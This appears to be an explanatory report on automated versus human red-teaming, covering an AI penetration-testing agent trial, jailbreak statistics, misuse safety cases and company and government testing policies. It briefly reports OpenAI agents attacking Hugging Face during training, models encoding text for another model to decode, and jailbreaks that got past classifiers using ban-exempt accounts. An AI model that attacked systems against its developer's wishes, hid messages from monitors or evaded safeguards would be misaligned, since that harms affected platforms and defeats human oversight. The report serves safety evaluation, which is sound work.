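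Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page for remote access. ARTEMIS, which struggles with graphical interfaces, looked at the same page, searched online for known problems with the software, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. More generally, the best professionals tended to push further into a system after finding a way in, while ARTEMIS usually submitted the finding and started something else.

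ARTEMIS also had advantages. Several professionals broke into a server-management system through its modern web interface. An older server had the same flaw, but its encryption was so outdated that browsers refused to open the page, and the professionals gave up. ARTEMIS worked from the command line, ignored the warning and got in. It could also follow several leads at once, whereas one of the best professionals noted that a server looked worth investigating and never went back to it.

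Lin and colleagues then tested whether ARTEMIS had missed vulnerabilities because it lacked skill. They chose four that people had found and the agent had not, and gave the GPT-5 version hints at five levels of detail, with up to two hours for each. It found the target in eight of the 20 attempts and found each of the four at least once. They conclude that ARTEMIS can usually carry out an attack but has trouble recognizing what is worth attacking. Because the hints came from people who already knew the answer, the result also suggests that an expert could help the agent find more by pointing it in the right direction.

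### Cost and conditions

Lin and colleagues write in their abstract that certain versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 is the cost of the GPT-5 version, which came seventh and was wrong nearly half the time. The version that came second cost $59 an hour.

Cost per valid finding is a fairer measure. At these rates, ten hours of work cost about $30 per valid finding for the cheaper version of ARTEMIS, $66 for the better version and $87 for the average professional. The gap between the better version and the professionals is modest, and the agent figures leave out the researcher who watched every session, the university employee who monitored the network and the time spent building ARTEMIS. However, the $87 figure also understates what the trial spent, because it paid its professionals well over $60 an hour.

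The conditions differed somewhat from those of a real attack or a normal penetration test. The university's IT staff knew about the trial and allowed actions that they would otherwise have blocked. Penetration tests usually last one to two weeks, and a longer test might favor people who investigate more deeply or agents that can run continuously. Ten people and two versions of one agent are too few for statistical tests.

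According to an appendix, the team designed a second version of its agent, ARTEMIS, after studying how one of the strongest professionals worked. It isn't clear whether that version is one of the two in the ranking. If it is, ARTEMIS's result is partly due to one of the people it competed with.

### AI vulnerability discovery in 2026

The trial used models from 2025, so it probably understates what current agents can do. For example, Anthropic's older models could usually complete the offensive tasks in its 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5.

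AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, announced in 2026 that it had found 38 in OpenEMR, one of the systems Austin and Williams tested in 2011. Outsiders can check the 38 because they are listed in CVE, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, which makes the claim stronger than a success rate measured in private.

A count of discoveries is weak evidence of how the system compares with people, because it leaves out how many false alarms employees had to discard, how many flaws remain and what a professional would have found in the same code for the same money. A high place on a bug-bounty leaderboard is similarly weak evidence, because it reflects volume as much as skill. Points add up with every valid report, so a program that attacks hundreds of websites can outrank a person who finds one much harder flaw.

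### What carries over to language models

In software security, as in the red-teaming studies, people and programs find different flaws, partly because they examine different material. Static analysis covers code, scanners check responses, and a person with a browser sees the page. Similarly, GPT-Red has practiced mostly on planted instructions, while Scale AI's red-teamers worked through long conversations. A developer who uses only one method will probably miss most of what the other would have found.

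How well a program is built matters as much as whether a person or a program does the attacking. GPT-5 went from last place to the middle of the ranking when Lin and colleagues ran it inside a better agent. Tuning also made attacks on circuit breakers far more successful.

Software companies have faced the same pressure to automate. Automated tools are easy to repeat, produce a record for auditors and don't need scarce experts. Elder (2024), in *Applying Software Security Assessments in Realistic Contexts*, concludes that using more techniques can improve results, but that practitioners often consider a lower baseline sufficient. Developers of language models could easily settle for a baseline too, especially if an automated test produces a low attack success rate that looks good in a report.

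### What does not carry over

The comparison with software security is weakest after someone finds a flaw. A software flaw has a location, testers can usually reproduce it, and a correct fix stops the same attack every time. The university fixed all the flaws found in Lin and colleagues' trial before publication.

A jailbreak has no faulty line of code to fix. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but then has to test how far the protection extends. GPT-5.6, for example, did much worse on attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of its training. A model's answers also vary, so an attack that fails 50 times may work on the next try.

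Fixes for models are also more likely to inconvenience ordinary users, because a stricter filter blocks more legitimate requests, while a patched website normally works as before.

Confirming a jailbreak is also harder than confirming a software flaw, because someone has to judge the model's answer. Software testers disagree about severity too, as they did over the 233 downgraded flaws, but they seldom disagree for long about whether a flaw exists.

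Software security also has agreed lists of what to look for. Elder and colleagues found that systematic manual testing uncovered at least one vulnerability in nine of the ten categories on a widely used list of web security risks, while the other techniques covered seven. Such lists contain only known types of flaw, but testers can use them to see which of those a search has missed. Language models have no comparable list. Scale AI's seven tactics describe what its red-teamers did, not everything that could work, and nobody can say what share of a model's weaknesses a test has covered.

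Distinct weaknesses are also easier to count in software than in language models. Elder and colleagues traced 787 correct scanner alerts to 23 vulnerabilities by checking which alerts had the same cause in the software. When two jailbreaks work on a model, there is usually no way to tell from its internals whether one weakness explains both.

Of the flaws found in software, design flaws most resemble the weaknesses of language models. A model can't dependably distinguish its user's request from instructions in an outsider's email, so training it on more emails containing injected instructions resembles fixing individual bugs in a system that never checks permissions. Agents that plan their actions before reading untrusted material are closer to a redesign, but they can do less. There is no equivalent redesign so far for jailbreaks that seek forbidden knowledge, because the dangerous answer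 draws on the same abilities that make the model useful to a chemist or a programmer.

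## What automated red-teaming can support in a claim of misuse robustness

Developers can't easily remove dangerous knowledge from a model without making it less useful, so they have to show that their safeguards keep that knowledge from people who would misuse it. If a good attack program finds no jailbreaks, that doesn't by itself show that misuse is blocked, because the conclusion rests on several inferences that can each fail.

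| Inference | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The grader recorded no successes, so no attack succeeded | The grader missed some |
| No attack succeeded, so this program rarely succeeds | The test was too small, or its attempts were nearly identical |
| This program rarely succeeds, so other attackers rarely do | People or other programs use attacks that this one doesn't try |
| The tested version resists attack, so the released product does too | The product has different settings, filters or access rules |
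| The product resists attack today, so it will next month | Someone finds a new jailbreak and shares it |
| Attackers can't get answers to the test requests, so they can't do harm | The requests leave out what a real attacker would ask |

Statistics can show whether the test was big enough, but they help little with the other problems.

### No successes in 240 attempts

Suppose a program attacks a model once on each of 240 harmful requests, the number in Scale AI's experiment, and every attack fails. If each attack had an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of 240 failures would be (1 − p)^240. With p at 1%, that is about 9%, so a model that fails once in a hundred attacks would still pass this test fairly often. The chance of a clean result drops to 5% when

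(1 − p)^240 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/240) ≈ 1.2%

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1.2%. For any large number of attempts n, the bound is close to 3/n.

A rate of 1.2% matters if an attacker can keep trying. The table shows the bound for tests of different sizes. The last column gives the chance that an attacker with 100 independent tries succeeds at least once if the true rate equals the bound.

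| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 240 | 1.2% | 71% |
| 2,400 | 0.12% | 12% |
| 24,000 | 0.012% | 1.2% |

Even if a test finds no successful attacks, the true success rate could plausibly be high enough that an attacker who makes as many attempts as the developer did would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The test is therefore reassuring only about attackers who make far fewer attempts.

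The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the program attacks 24 requests ten times each, and the outcome depends entirely on the request, the test has 24 results, not 240, and the bound is 11.7%. The same mistake is easy to make with search programs, because each query builds on the ones before it. A program that sends 800 queries in each of 30 scenarios sends 24,000 in total, but if it never succeeds, the developer has only 30 failed searches. The bound on the share of scenarios that such a search would break is then 9.5%.

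The upper bound rises further if the grader misses successful attacks. If it detects only half of them, 240 recorded failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 2.5%.

Most importantly, the bound covers only attacks like those the program tried. Automated attacks had a 0% success rate against CYGNET, but people succeeded on 70.4% of behaviors. A larger automated test would have lowered the bound on the automated success rate without revealing this weakness.

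Developers don't know what share of real attacks resemble the program's, but suppose it were 90%. After 240 failed attempts by the program, the success rate on those attacks would be at most 1.2%, but the success rate on the remaining 10% could be anything up to 100%. The overall rate could then be as high as 0.9 × 1.2% + 10%, or about 11%. Even a million failed attempts would barely lower this figure.

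The same problem affects tests of monitors, the systems that watch AI agents for harmful actions. The AI Security Institute published a case study in November 2026 on how the choice of attack strategy can make these tests misleading.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries used such arguments before AI developers did. A company using this format has to write out the inferences between its test results and its conclusion, so others can look for the weak ones.

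Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do anything dangerous enough to need special protection. In a control case, the model has dangerous abilities, and the developer argues that its safeguards prevent their misuse. Attacks on safeguards matter mainly for control cases.

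The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommend a five-step process for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including those that limit what the system will do, those that limit who can use it and those that keep the protection working over time.
3. Collect evidence that the safeguards work.
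4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether all this justifies the claim, and show the reasoning to outsiders for criticism.

For the third step, the institute lists red-teaming, static tests on existing data and automated attacks with AI as possible evidence. It recommends that third parties either gather the evidence or check what the developer gathered.

### From red-teamers' hours to expected harm

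Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the institute, show in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* how an imaginary developer might follow these principles. The developer claims that its AI assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm by helping novices, whom the paper defines as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

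Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to answer them, in any order, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards). Each red-teamer's results are plotted as a curve of the number of requests answered against the time spent evading safeguards. This method does not use attack success rate. A safeguard that eventually fails can still be good enough if it fails slowly.

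An "uplift model" turns the curves into an estimate of risk. For any situation A, such as a world without the assistant, the expected harm per year is

R(A) = a · D · ∫ p_A(t) · f_T(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts to cause large-scale harm, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, and f_T(t) describes how long people try before giving up. The function p_A(t) is the chance of success after time t. The harm the assistant adds is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant.

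The red team's result enters through the time that safeguards cost an attacker. If a novice makes Q useful requests a day, then r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes E(r) more days, the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In an invented example, five people a year each spend 60 days on a misuse attempt. Evading the safeguards takes two days for every day of useful work, so each person gets as much done in 60 days with the protected assistant as in 20 days with the unprotected one.

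| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 0.05 | |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the added harm, but this estimate depends on how good the red-teamers were. If real attackers needed only one day of evasion per day of work, they could do as much in 60 days as in 30 days with the unprotected assistant. If that gave them a 4% chance of success, the assistant would add 0.15 successes a year, three times the earlier estimate.

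Clymer and colleagues therefore spend much of the paper on the human red-teamers. The developer hires contractors who are skilled at evading safeguards, pays them bonuses for success, drops those who do much worse than the others, and makes sure none of them owns shares in the company. It also runs a public bounty program. Red-teamers may use anything a novice could use, including other AI models, black-market jailbreaks and a cash budget.

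### Bans, repairs and the one-month rule

The imaginary developer measures account bans and jailbreak repairs partly on their own, because constant bans would leave the red-teamers little time to attack.

When red-teamers in the main test would have lost their accounts, the developer tells them so but lets them keep the accounts and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate red team estimates the size of the penalty by trying to get around the service's identity checks and open new accounts. Experts adjust the estimate for methods that would be illegal to test.

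The developer adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data and updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours. During the test it also updates them whenever a red-teamer has obtained three answers, because the experts think a novice could use no more than three a day. Otherwise, a red-teamer with a working jailbreak could get answers to the whole list of requests in one afternoon, faster than a real user could use them.

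The case also has to cover the time after release, when many more people will attack the system. The developer keeps red-teaming and promises that if its risk estimate approaches the limit, it will improve the safeguards or, at worst, restrict access within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the limit because novices need a long time to turn answers into harm, so a response within one month would be fast enough.

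The simulation's numbers are only illustrative. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that developers can choose cautious values. They also say that the argument fails when an attacker can do serious damage with a few requests or within a few days, so it is probably harder to apply to some cyberattacks than to biological weapons, which take a novice much longer to make.

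### Where an attack program fits

The example safety case defines the red team as people. This matters partly because its main measurement is human time, which running a program doesn't measure. A thousand failed queries might represent a minute of computation or a year of a careful person's work, depending on how quickly the service would have closed the accounts.

Attack programs still belong in the test because a red-teamer may use them as tools, and a company that tested only with people typing prompts by hand might not learn that its classifiers can be broken cheaply. UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, for example, cost far less than the novice's budget, but it relied on accounts exempt from bans. Account closures and identity checks provide most of the protection against such an attack, so the separate test of bans becomes more important than the red-teamers' success against the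 classifiers.

To replace human red-teamers altogether, a program would have to meet the standard that Clymer and colleagues set for them, which is to be more capable on average than the novices they represent. OpenAI's GPT-Red might meet it for prompt injection. There is less evidence for misuse jailbreaks, and the developer would need some way to convert the program's effort into the equivalent time for a novice.

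The example case also requires that the developer not train its safeguards on the red team's attacks, except through the ordinary repairs that real attackers would face too. Otherwise the safeguards may resist only the red team, so a developer that trains with one attacker needs a different one for the test. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the model's resistance to GPT-Red couldn't count as this kind of evidence.

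### What rules and company policies ask for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, but doesn't specify whether people or programs must do it. The accompanying code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists red-teaming as one of several evaluation methods. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

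OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on May 28, summarizes how the company meets the EU code and a California law on frontier AI. Before release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations to judge whether a model has reached a new tier of dangerous ability. Some of these evaluations can help show that a model hasn't reached a new tier, but passing them doesn't prove that it has. To check the results, OpenAI considers other evidence, "such as human expert red-teaming", expert consultations and expensive third-party tests.

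This passage is about what the model can do. It doesn't commit OpenAI to having people attack the safeguards, although the company has done so in practice. OpenAI does promise in the framework to assess how effective the safeguards are and to give a written justification for accepting the remaining risk. The justification has to include foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, which is useful because a new jailbreak could be one of them.

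OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, goes further in one respect, arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

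According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's training safety guidelines require a second team member to look for holes in the safety case and write a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.

However, the guidelines don't address misuse by customers. They concern models that act against their developer's wishes during training, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that they cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. The dissenting report would also suit a misuse case, since someone whose job is to find weaknesses would presumably ask which attacks the program never tried.

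By November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes safety reviews of both models and safeguards before each stage from research to public release. For the research stage, OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to attack the barriers that keep a model off the internet. Automated attackers suit this test because the attacker OpenAI worries about at that stage is itself a program.

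The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that US agencies issued voluntary guidance in October on AI agents that act without instructions, recommending that companies red-team their controls with both humans and AI systems. OpenAI has given four outside organizations access to its internal models and systems. Their work mostly concerns whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring would catch them if they didn't, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

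None of these documents appears to require human attacks on misuse safeguards before release. However, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that human experts often carry out red-teaming, although some companies automate it.

The documents also don't settle how much testing is enough. GovAI, an AI policy research organization, observes in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them between companies. It recommends that companies publish standard reports on how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they have. It also recommends a separate report for each way a company offers a model, since the same model may have different safeguards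 for different customers. Today's tests mostly examine the safeguards on the model itself and neglect access controls and monitoring after release.

### The case for programs

The strongest practical argument for automated attacks is that products change constantly. The hypothetical developer in the example safety case updates its safeguards every day, and no company could hire experts to attack each version. A program can attack every version overnight, with the same requests and budget, and leave a record that an auditor can check.

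Automated attacks are also better than human red-teamers for comparing versions of a model. Suppose a developer runs the same 1,000 attacks on an old and a new version. Five work on both, 15 only on the old version and 30 only on the new one, so the success rate has risen from 2% to 3.5%. If the versions were equally robust, each of the 45 attacks that worked on only one version would be equally likely to have worked on either, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would happen only about 4% of the time. The new version is therefore probably less robust to these attacks. Human red-teamers couldn't run this comparison well, because they would use what they learned from attacking the first version when they attacked the second.

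Ahmad and colleagues point out that human tests go out of date, since a later update may remove the weaknesses that red-teamers found or add others. Human testing also creates risks. Red-teamers learn jailbreaks that could do harm if they spread, and they get early access to models, which could give them an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

When human red-teamers fail to find a jailbreak, the result is no more conclusive than when a program fails. Anthropic's red-teamers found no full universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours of testing its second-generation classifiers. At 95% confidence, that result only rules out a discovery rate higher than about one per 570 hours, or three weeks of full-time work for five people. This assumes that every hour is equally productive and that future attackers resemble the testers. The same assumptions weaken automated tests.

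### The case for people

These arguments are reasons to run automated attacks more often than human red-teaming, but not to replace human red-teamers. The saved attacks used to compare versions must first be found, and a list that never grows measures only whether old problems have returned.

People are also more likely to notice things nobody had thought to measure. Ahmad and colleagues report that red-teamers discovered GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as Base64, a common way of encoding data. OpenAI then built tests of whether the model could encode a text for another model to decode. The tests were a good use of automation, but OpenAI knew to build them only because red-teamers had been exploring the model.

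Human tests also use the kind of attacker that a misuse case is usually about. If five experts with realistic accounts and budgets each need more than 100 hours to get a useful answer, that is imperfect evidence that most novices would need longer. If an automated program finds no successful attack in thousands of queries, we can't draw a similar conclusion about people unless someone has compared the program with people on the same system.

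### What each kind of evidence can carry

One confirmed successful attack proves that the safeguards can fail, whether a person or an automated method found it. Each further claim requires its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Automated attacks | Human red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks have stopped working and stay fixed | Strong, because a program can replay them on every version | Possible but wasteful |
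| One version resists attack better than another | Strong for the attacks tested, if the developer trained neither version on them | Weak, because people learn between versions |
| The safeguards are at least this weak | Strong, once someone confirms that the answers are harmful | Strong, on the same condition |
| A skilled person needs at least this much time | Weak, unless the program has been matched with people | Good for testers like these, under similar conditions |
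| The developer has found most kinds of weakness | Weak | Weak, but better with varied testers |
| Misuse is blocked | Cannot support it | Cannot support it |

A developer can still make a useful claim without the last row. For example, it could say that a named attack program failed on 2,400 different requests against the product as sold, that ten experts with ordinary accounts needed a median of 90 hours to get their first useful answer, and that the developer closes an account after a stated number of blocked requests. It could add that the claim lapses if anyone publishes a universal jailbreak or if the product gets a new feature that neither the program nor the experts have attacked.
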